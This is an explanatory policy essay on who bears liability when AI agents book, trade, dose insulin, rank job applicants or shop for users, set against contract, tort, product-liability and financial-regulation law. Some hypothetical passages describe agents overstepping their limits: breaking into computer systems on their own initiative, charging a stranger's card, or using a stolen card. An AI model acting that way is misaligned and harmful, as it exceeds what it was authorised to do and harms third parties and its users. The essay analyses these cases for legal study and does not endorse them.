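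The travel company had more control because it wrote the assistant's instructions, chose the search tool and decided that a booking needed no approval. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argue that the technical infrastructure around an agent can constrain it more strongly than the law constrains a human agent. They also want agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch problems. Only the travel company could easily have added that step.

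The model's developer is further from the booking but may be the only company able to correct the fault. Suppose the model confuses months in one booking out of 10,000, and 500 companies each use it for 20,000 bookings a month. Each company would see about two wrong bookings a month and might blame its customers for them. Together, the companies would see about 1,000, enough to reveal a pattern if they report them.

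Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review. In agency law, the principal is the person an agent acts for. Lee argues that developers' lasting but hidden influence over AI agents fits none of agency law's categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some duties on developers. She proposes adapting duties such as loyalty to cover this influence. That would help most if a developer had secretly steered the assistant towards a particular airline, but it would do little about an accidental error in the dates.

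Gateways are good at stopping errors they can recognize without knowing what the customer wanted, which is why US brokers must have automatic limits on the orders they send to an exchange. But an airline can't tell from a July booking that the customer needed June. Gateways may also be able to exclude agents entirely. Amazon has sued Perplexity over a browser agent that shops through customers' accounts, and a district court preliminarily barred it from doing so. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the court rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. The order is on hold during an appeal. If Amazon wins, gateways will have less excuse for admitting an agent they know to be dangerous, but they could also use the ruling to shut out competitors.

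### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

The airline's claim to its $3,000 depends on law older than language models. The E-SIGN Act, a US federal statute from 2000, defines an electronic agent as an automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records without a person's review at the time. A contract made by such a program is still enforceable if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

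The July booking is very probably attributable to the user, who asked for flights and supplied a card. The case would be harder if the user had asked only for a comparison of fares, because the assistant would have lacked actual authority to buy. The airline might still rely on apparent authority, which exists if the user's own words or conduct made it reasonable to believe that the assistant was authorized to buy. A saved card and password might be enough, though courts have not settled this for AI agents.

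A human travel agent who exceeded their authority could also have to compensate the airline personally. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so if the user isn't bound, the airline must bear the loss or find a company to sue.

State law does let people undo some mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can get out of the contract if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. The rule protects a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. It doesn't fit the wedding guest's case, because the guest's own assistant made the error, probably after clicking through a confirmation page.

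The general law of mistake is also unlikely to help, because it usually matters whether the other side knew or should have known about the error, and a July ticket looks normal. Even a bizarre price may not be enough to undo a contract. In 2017, after a fault in the software of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs on the exchange agreed trades at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed them. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The court considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known when writing it. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody who builds a language model knows in advance what it will agree to pay for a particular flight.

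The legislation distinguishes action from advice, because a program is an electronic agent only if it operates without a person's review. But the distinction hardly affects who owes the airline. If the assistant had stopped for approval and the user had tapped "book", the user would have made the contract directly and owed the same $3,000.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

After paying the airline, the user may try to recover the money from someone else. California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used the AI from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The travel company therefore couldn't escape liability by arguing that the assistant had chosen July without any human instruction.

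The statute removes one defence but doesn't create a new claim. As Baker McKenzie notes, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the plaintiff's own fault. The travel company could point out that the user ignored a confirmation email for a week. The user would also need a legal basis for the claim. Negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so the user would probably have to rely on the contract with the travel company, and its terms may limit what the company owes.

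Some victims may therefore still have nobody to sue. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a warning from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally liable. For example, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that any person intended it, and California's statute doesn't supply that intent.

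The gap is smaller for claims based on carelessness. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common claim that an AI's unpredictability prevents a court from finding causation. He compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts already decide whether an error or the illness caused the harm. He would also treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. The malpractice comparison is helpful, but a patient's lawyer can usually find a doctor to explain what should have happened, whereas even the developer may not know why a model confused two months.

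Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a way around that difficulty. If a model does something that closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. An assistant that charged the flights to a stranger's card would probably meet this test, while one that confused June and July might not.

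California's rule covers any AI alleged to have caused harm, whether it advised or acted, so it can apply to a chatbot that recommended the wrong flight. The rule matters more when the AI acts, because a company whose software only gave advice would normally blame the customer's decision, which the statute still allows.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerns wrong advice. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought his tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

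In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

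The tribunal rejected the usual reason for treating advice leniently. Moffatt could have checked the answer by following the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. This seems right for a company describing its own prices. But the decision doesn't bind other courts. It would also be harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that misdescribes Air Canada's policy, because the assistant's provider doesn't set the policy and may have told users to verify important facts.

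The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, so the tribunal's reasoning should also cover a chatbot that acts. It would be odd for the airline to owe compensation when its chatbot describes a fare wrongly but not when the chatbot books the wrong one. The wedding guest could make a similar argument against the travel company, which offered the assistant specifically for booking flights.

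### The EU's revised product liability directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

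Several of its rules suit AI agents well. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after release. A manufacturer is liable for a defect in an update under its control, even if the original version was safe. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, a rule called joint and several liability.

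But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. The $3,000 for the wrong flights is a purely financial loss, so the wedding guest would recover nothing under the directive. If an assistant turned off the heating in January and a burst pipe caused $3,000 of damage to the user's home, the damage could be covered. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, so claims for the flights depend on national law.

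The directive doesn't formally separate software that advises from software that acts, but one of its recitals says that information isn't a product, which may have a similar effect. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

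If an AI system recommends a harmful dose, its maker could describe the answer as information, while the patient could say the software is a product that malfunctioned. The patient's view seems better, because the software calculates a new answer for each person, and a fault in that calculation is much like a fault in an insulin pump. Until a court decides, though, a patient has a more secure claim if the software delivered the dose itself.

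### Naming a responsible entity in advance

A rule can name a responsible entity before anything goes wrong, instead of assigning fault afterwards. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act does this for self-driving cars, and the US market access rule does something similar for orders that brokers send to an exchange. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress ensure the law assigns liability to a responsible human or company when a model acts without human oversight.

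This helps most with ordinary losses. If an expert charged $400 an hour and needed 20 hours to work out whether the model, the search tool or the travel company's instructions produced the July date, the investigation would cost $8,000, far more than the flights. With a named entity, the user would know whom to ask for the money, and the entity could insure itself and recover the loss from its suppliers. It would also have a stronger reason to prevent the error than three companies that each expect another to pay.

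Choosing that entity is much harder for a general agent than for a car. A car has a manufacturer that integrates its parts, and driving is one task that a regulator can test. The wedding guest's assistant combines a model, the travel company's instructions, a search tool and the user's goal, and any of them might have caused the mistake. The search tool might have returned a July flight under a June heading, or the travel company might have told the assistant to prefer the cheapest fare within 60 days. The travel company could also replace the model or the tool next month, so approving the old combination would give little assurance about the new one.

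A model product liability bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would treat the developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable) as its manufacturer unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters it. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with each one's share based on its contribution. Suppose a court found the travel company 60% responsible for the $3,000, the developer 30% and the search company 10%. The user could collect the full amount from the travel company, which would then seek $900 from the developer and $300 from the search company. If the search company had gone bankrupt, the other two would bear its share.

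The bill would also void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. Without such a rule, the developer could make the travel company promise to cover all claims as a condition of using the model. These promises might be reasonable between two large companies that can negotiate, but a small travel company would probably have to accept the developer's terms.

A user can also be a deployer. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, defines a deployer to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. Under that definition, the wedding guest could be both the deployer and the victim. The definition makes more sense for a hobbyist who downloads a model, connects it to a bank account and removes the approval step, because no travel company is involved.

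When a business offers an agent to the public, it is probably the best party to hold responsible for ordinary transactions. It sold the service, chose the agent's tools and permissions, and has the customer's contact details. It can also demand compensation from a developer whose model keeps making the same mistake. This works less well when someone who is not a customer suffers a large loss, which might bankrupt the business without affecting the developer.

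### The SAFE AI Act and the case for developer liability

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put some of those losses on developers. It would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bill has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The sponsors released an outline on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

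The clause distinguishes action from advice more clearly than most existing law, since it concerns what a model does. The clause would probably not help the wedding guest, who requested the booking and so isn't a third party to it. A stranger whose card the assistant had charged would be in a much better position. Much will also depend on whose intention counts. The developer almost never intends a harmful act, but the user may have, and a developer will object to paying for what a criminal told its model to do.

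Proposals set different standards for responsibility. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a bill on hacking by AI agents, announced by Senator Josh Hawley. That bill would hold developers responsible for recklessly designing an agent and users responsible for recklessly deploying one. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so this standard would leave many victims without compensation. It would also give companies less reason to look for unknown risks.

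Supporters of strict liability, which applies even when a developer wasn't careless, argue that developers should pay for the harm their products cause others. At the same Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability would make AI companies ask what would make their systems safe, not just what would satisfy a regulator. The institute acknowledges that the strongest objection is the effect on innovation, but replies that developers would pay only for harm they caused.

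For small losses, that cost can be modest. In the earlier illustration, the model made 1,000 wrong bookings out of 10 million each month. If each cost $3,000, full compensation would be $3 million a month, or 30 cents a booking. The developer could raise its price by that amount, or spend less than $3 million a month on fixing the fault. Catastrophic harm is different because the damages could exceed everything the company owns, which is the most it can lose.

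Several Republican senators at the hearing stressed that the United States must keep up with China in AI. Hyperdimensional, a policy newsletter, objects more specifically that contracts can deal with many harms, including some to third parties, and that tort law should have a narrow role. This is persuasive for the wedding guest and the travel company, who can agree in advance on who pays for a wrong booking, but a stranger whose card the assistant charged had no chance to agree to anything. Hyperdimensional accepts that contracts don't solve every such case but says harm to truly uninvolved bystanders is probably rare. If so, making developers pay for it shouldn't cost them much.

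Developers can also fairly object to being held responsible for deliberate misuse. A federal policy framework described in The Fulcrum would not hold them responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That rule could still make them pay for an agent's unintended acts, provided that courts can tell the two apart. A user who orders an agent to steal card numbers has misused it, but one who asks for cheap flights hasn't, even if the agent then uses a stolen card.

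### Where the $3,000 falls

For the wedding flights, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the assistant acted or advised:

| Rule | The assistant books July by itself | The assistant recommends July and the user books |
|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act and state contract law | The user owes the airline | The user owes the airline |
| California's statute | The user pays unless they can prove a claim; the companies can't blame the AI's autonomy | The same, but the companies have a better argument that the user was at fault |
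| *Moffatt*, if a court followed its reasoning | The travel company pays if it was careless | The travel company pays if it was careless and the user reasonably relied on it |
| EU product liability directive | The user, because the loss is purely financial | The user, for the same reason |
| SAFE AI Act, as drafted | Probably the user, who is not a third party | The user, because the model took no action |

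The user therefore usually bears the loss unless they can show that someone else should. A small claims tribunal like the one in *Moffatt* makes bringing a claim affordable, but the user still has to show that the travel company was careless. A legislature could instead require businesses that sell booking assistants to refund purchases that clearly contradict the user's instructions. The user would then need only the stored request for 12 June to recover the $3,000, and the travel company could argue with its suppliers over who caused the error.

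## One agent tested under each rule

General assistants do work that finance, medicine and employment law regulate separately, and users can often choose how much the assistant does alone. Suppose four people use the same assistant:

- A saver in Munich wants it to rebalance a 40,000-euro portfolio. The target is 60% shares and 40% bonds, but the portfolio now holds 28,000 euros of shares and 12,000 of bonds, so 4,000 euros should move into bonds.
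- A patient in Ohio with type 2 diabetes wants it to adjust their insulin dose.
- The owner of a ten-person firm in Denver wants it to rank 60 applicants for one job.
- A shopper in California wants it to buy household goods on websites.

Each of them can let the assistant suggest a step, prepare it and wait for one tap, or act within limits and report afterwards. The insulin rows below assume a company offers the assistant for that purpose, and the hiring rows apply Colorado's rules from January 2027.

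| Job | Setting | Category | Who bears the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, Germany | Suggests | No regulated service, in the Dutch regulator's view | No one | None for the advice itself |
| | Prepares | Execution of a client's order | Bank or broker | Show the costs and carry out the order properly |
| | Acts | Portfolio management, if ESMA's view of copy trading applies | Bank or broker | Hold the right licence, assess suitability, report regularly |
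| Insulin, United States | Suggests | Medical device | Maker | Obtain FDA clearance and report harmful incidents |
| | Prepares | Medical device | Maker | The same |
| | Acts | Automated insulin controller | Maker | The same, and record commands and faults |
| Hiring, Colorado | Suggests | Presumed influence on a consequential decision | Employer | Give notice and explanations; offer correction and human review |
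| | Prepares | The same | Employer | The same |
| | Acts | Influence on a consequential decision | Employer | The same |
| Shopping, California | Suggests | No special category | No one | None beyond general consumer law |
| | Prepares | The shopper's own purchase | Shopper | Pay the seller |
| | Acts | Purchase through an electronic agent | Shopper, if the purchase is attributable to them | Pay the seller |

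### How assistants reach an account

Brokers already offer all three settings. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live customer accounts between January and June 2026. Some let the agent only read the account, some require the customer to approve each order, and some let the agent trade alone in a separate sub-account. None lets the agent withdraw or move the customer's money, which protects against theft but not against bad trades.

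Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets a company offer outside assistants a defined set of tools. A Munich bank with more than a million customers announced such a connection on 25 August (Scalable Capital, 2026). Its *Agentic Investing* page lists read-only, restricted and full access. Customers approve orders in the bank's app, and the assistant never handles payments.

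Interactive Brokers, a US broker, has moved faster towards letting AI assistants act. In early June it sent every order from an assistant to a review tab, according to Chmiel. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* now also describes autonomous trading in an "AI Partition", a separate part of the account that the customer funds with a limited amount of cash. The assistant can trade certain shares and share options there but cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks.

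To qualify, a customer must approve and submit at least ten AI-prepared trades of $100 or more over two weeks. This resembles Utah's staged approach to AI prescribing but produces much weaker evidence, because a physician reviews the prescriptions in Utah, whereas a customer can qualify here by approving ten orders without reading them. The broker plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative, which could at least check what the customer understands.

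An assistant that works through a web browser doesn't need any of these connections. It can use whatever the customer can use on the broker's website, and Interactive Brokers warns that linking such an agent gives it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". The same assistant can therefore have strict limits through one of these connections and almost none through a browser, and the person using it may not notice the difference.

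### The approved trade

The saver's tap on "approve" changes which client-protection rules apply. The service isn't portfolio management, because the saver must approve each transaction before it happens. ESMA's *Supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading services* (2023) names investment advice, passing on orders and executing them as the main alternatives. Scalable says the assistant's output isn't the bank's advice, which leaves execution. The bank must show the saver the costs or a key information document before the trade, and the saver must confirm it.

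The tap makes no difference under ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA lists deciding to rebalance a portfolio under predefined rules as an example of setting an order's terms, so an investment firm that used the assistant this way would be engaged in algorithmic trading. But the duties to test and limit algorithms apply to investment firms and certain members of trading venues, and the saver is neither.

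The bank probably doesn't take on those duties by connecting the saver to the market, either. The rules on direct electronic access make a firm responsible for its clients' algorithms, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) excludes ordinary online brokerage, where clients can't control the fraction of a second at which an order enters the market. The duties could still arise from ESMA's unclear statement about executing orders from another participant's algorithm, but its example involves two firms, which is a poor match for a consumer using a chatbot.

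This gap is acceptable for one saver, because a 4,000-euro order won't disturb the market. It is harder to defend if many savers use the same model. If 50,000 of Scalable's customers each sold 4,000 euros of similar funds in the same hour, the sales would total 200 million euros. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator, warns that similar models may react to the same information in the same way. In April 2025, a false post about US tariffs set off trading that moved the S&P 500 share index from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain within minutes.

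Chmiel found that nine of the ten brokers and vendors named Claude as a supported model, so many customers may rely on similar advice. But savers who have different goals and ask on different days will spread out their orders. None of the ten firms could test for the combined effect of these orders, but a broker could monitor it across its customers' accounts.

Approval is also a poor substitute for a suitability assessment. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes an experiment in which the investment firm Elm Wealth gave four AI models historical newspaper front pages and had them make simulated trades without knowing what the market did next. Over roughly 200 sessions, Claude beat human players in 76% and ChatGPT did in 63%. The models predicted the market's direction relatively well but took too much risk, with average positions in shares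 of 7 to 12 times their capital.

At ten times capital, the saver's 40,000 euros would control 400,000 euros of shares, and a 5% fall would cost half the savings. According to Elm, the US stock market has moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000. The instruction "put my money to work" leaves the assistant much more room for this mistake than a fixed 60/40 target does. Ruppert similarly lists missing domain knowledge among the risks of general-purpose agents. A suitability assessment would address this risk, but the saver's purchase of an ordinary fund doesn't require one.

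### Before and after the approval step

If the assistant only suggests the change instead of making it, the saver may have no more protection. AFM considers that investment recommendations from general-purpose AI tools fall outside both MiFID II and the EU's rules on market abuse. It also says that MiFID II reserves personalised advice to authorised firms. These statements are hard to reconcile, because an unauthorised company that gives personal advice as a business would normally be in breach of MiFID II rather than outside its scope.

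The use of a chatbot can't be the reason for the exemption, because the European Commission says that a recommendation delivered only over the internet can still be personal. The wording of the answer matters more. "Move 4,000 euros from shares into bonds" concerns types of investment, which the Commission treats as generic advice, whereas "sell this fund and buy that one" names particular instruments. An assistant could give only the first answer and leave the saver to choose a fund, but most people who ask for help would then ask which fund to choose.

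If the assistant trades on its own, ESMA's view that automatic copy trading is portfolio management matters. ESMA regards clicking an "autocopy" button as effectively giving the firm a mandate. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) extended this approach to crypto-assets, so the regulator evidently doesn't consider it outdated.

eToro (2026), a trading platform, takes a different view of its AI Agent Portfolios. The customer sets an objective, an amount of money and some rules, and the agent then trades without approval for each transaction. eToro says that this isn't portfolio management by eToro, that the customer is responsible for all the agent's trades, and that no compensation scheme or ombudsman covers the losses.

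eToro neither builds nor supervises the agent, which counts in its favour. But ESMA holds copy-trading platforms responsible even though they don't choose the copied investor's trades. That reasoning seems to apply to a broker that designs an autonomous mode, creates a separate portfolio for the agent and executes its orders without the client's involvement. It would be unfair to extend the same duty to a broker whose customer secretly gave a browser agent their password, because the broker may not know that the agent exists.

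Interactive Brokers plans its autonomous mode for customers of its US, UK, Australian and Singaporean companies and lists no EU company. *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (Praissman, 2026) offers the ordinary connection on the broker's European site. The broker doesn't explain the difference, but ESMA's view of automatic execution would be a good reason for caution.

### Insulin advice to a patient

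The patient's approval has almost no legal effect, because the FDA treats insulin advice to patients as a device function. If the assistant analysed data from a continuous glucose monitor, it would be a device even if it advised doctors instead of patients. Letting the assistant control a pump adds requirements to an already regulated product.

This makes sense because the patient can't easily set safe limits. The saver can decide to risk no more than 5,000 euros, since it is their money and they know what they need it for, but a patient who asks whether to take 12 or 14 units may not know whether 20 would be dangerous. With UpDoc, a clinician sets those limits.

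The strict rule may still not apply to the general assistant, because the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. So a patient might get the same dose from a cleared app and from a riskier chatbot that no regulator has examined.

The FDA has a partial answer in its policy on products with several functions. It can assess the function that makes a product a device, along with the effects of the other functions, without regulating them all as devices. For a general assistant, it could require evidence on insulin dosing but not on restaurant bookings. But the agency would first have to conclude that the company intended the assistant for dosing. If the patient writes a small program to connect the assistant to their own pump, there may be no company selling the combination.

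### Sixty applicants and an ordinary purchase

In Colorado, the employer has nearly the same duties in all three settings. Suppose the owner asks for a ranking, reads the top five of 60 applications and hires one person. At six minutes per application, the reading takes half an hour instead of six hours. The owner may have judged the five carefully, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 55. Colorado's presumption that the ranking influenced the decision is therefore correct for most of the applicants it protects.

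The owner could rebut the presumption by reading every application properly, but that would use up the time the assistant was supposed to save. If the owner approves all 59 rejections with one tap, the presumption is even harder to rebut. If the assistant sends the rejections without approval, there is nothing to rebut. In each case the firm owes the 59 rejected applicants an explanation.

The shopper's case is almost the reverse. When the assistant buys a product instead of recommending it, the assistant agrees to the purchase in the shopper's place, but no special regulator becomes involved. Suppose the assistant may spend up to $80 on a coffee machine. If it buys one, the shopper probably owes the price under the law on electronic agents, but no rule requires anyone to test or license the assistant, or to record why it chose that machine.

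Light treatment is reasonable for a coffee machine because the loss is small and the shopper can often return it. But the same "buy" tool could order a prescription drug, which brings in pharmacy law, or shares, which brings in a broker's duties. The shop, like the airline that sold the July flights, can't tell that an order is a mistake. The $80 limit therefore protects the shopper better than the seller's checks do, if it covers total spending and not just each purchase.

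### An operating domain for the assistant

Vehicle law would require a stated operating domain and a company that is responsible for what happens inside it, and the assistant mostly lacks both. The saver's domain might allow trades in four named index funds, up to 5,000 euros a month, only through the broker's connection. Interactive Brokers' partition sets real limits of this kind on the money, products and order types available to the assistant.

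However, nobody has to show that the assistant trades competently inside the partition, as a company must for a self-driving feature in the UK. Interactive Brokers also tells customers that they remain responsible for every order, even though they are allowed to leave the trading to the assistant. A comparable scheme for the saver would first require tests of how the assistant behaves inside the domain, and would then make the broker or the assistant's provider answer for its trades there.

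A different company would have to be responsible for each job. A licensed broker could be responsible for the portfolio, a device maker for the insulin and the business selling the shopping assistant for the purchases. The Denver employer is already responsible for hiring, but it can't correct the model, so the provider would need a supporting duty to investigate faults. A single authorisation for the whole assistant would cover such different work that users would learn very little from it about any one job.

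The assistant would also need an equivalent of the car's demand that the driver take over. If the saver asks for a fund outside the list, the assistant can stop and wait for days without much harm. It is also fairly safe to leave questions about rejections or coffee machines unanswered. The insulin pump can't just stop, because the patient may need insulin overnight. It would have to return to settings a clinician had chosen in advance.

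At Interactive Brokers, revoking the assistant's access doesn't automatically cancel its pending or partly completed orders. A customer who discovers a mistake might disconnect the assistant and assume that this is enough, while an order to sell remains open. Stopping a trading agent should therefore also cancel its open orders, unless the customer chooses to keep them.

### What each test needs

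Each of the six tests relies on something in its own field that a general assistant may not have:

| Test | What makes it work at home | Does the assistant meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority to decide | A licensed firm accepts the client's mandate | Only if a broker or other licensed firm accepts responsibility for its trades |
| Whether a machine sets an order's terms | An investment firm controls the algorithm, and orders pass through a market gateway | The gateway exists for trades, but the saver is not a firm |
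| Whether a clinician can check the reasoning | A trained reviewer has the basis for the advice and time to study it | No, when the patient is the reviewer |
| Who is driving | One bounded task, with a clear change of control and a named company | Partly, inside a trading partition; not across all four jobs |
| How much an output weighs | A list of serious decisions and an institution that makes them | Yes for hiring, but not for the other three jobs |
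| Scales of autonomy and harm | Someone can identify the function and estimate the harm before use | Only for one job and setting at a time |

The gateway condition is the easiest to extend to the other jobs, but their gateways are weaker. An insulin pump can refuse a dose above its maximum, and a card issuer can refuse a payment above $80, but neither can detect whether a smaller dose or payment is a mistake. Rejections to job applicants usually go out by ordinary email, which has no comparable control. The gateway must also apply limits. eToro tells customers who connect automated applications that it sets no default risk limits for them and that a faulty application can trade in a loop with no automatic circuit breaker.

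Some jobs could include a licensed reviewer. For example, the assistant could send its proposed insulin dose to the patient's clinic, where a nurse could check it against the readings and the treatment plan. This review would meet the condition on training, but the software would still be a device if it analysed a glucose monitor's data. Licensed review would cost too much for coffee machines, and no licensed profession exists to review a small firm's ranking of applicants.

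The list of decisions works well for hiring because the employer knows when it is filling a job, so its duty is clear. But the list doesn't give the assistant a reliable way to recognise the task. If the employer pastes in 60 CVs and asks which people "seem most organised", the request doesn't mention a decision, even though the answer may determine who gets an interview.

A risk scale has a similar problem before the work begins, because an assistant could use the same model for low-risk shopping and high-risk insulin advice. Grading each job and setting separately would be accurate, but a regulator could grade in advance only the jobs that someone has named. For the rest, the assistant would need a default, such as stopping for approval before it spends money, contacts other people or changes a medical device. The user would still have to read each request before approving it.
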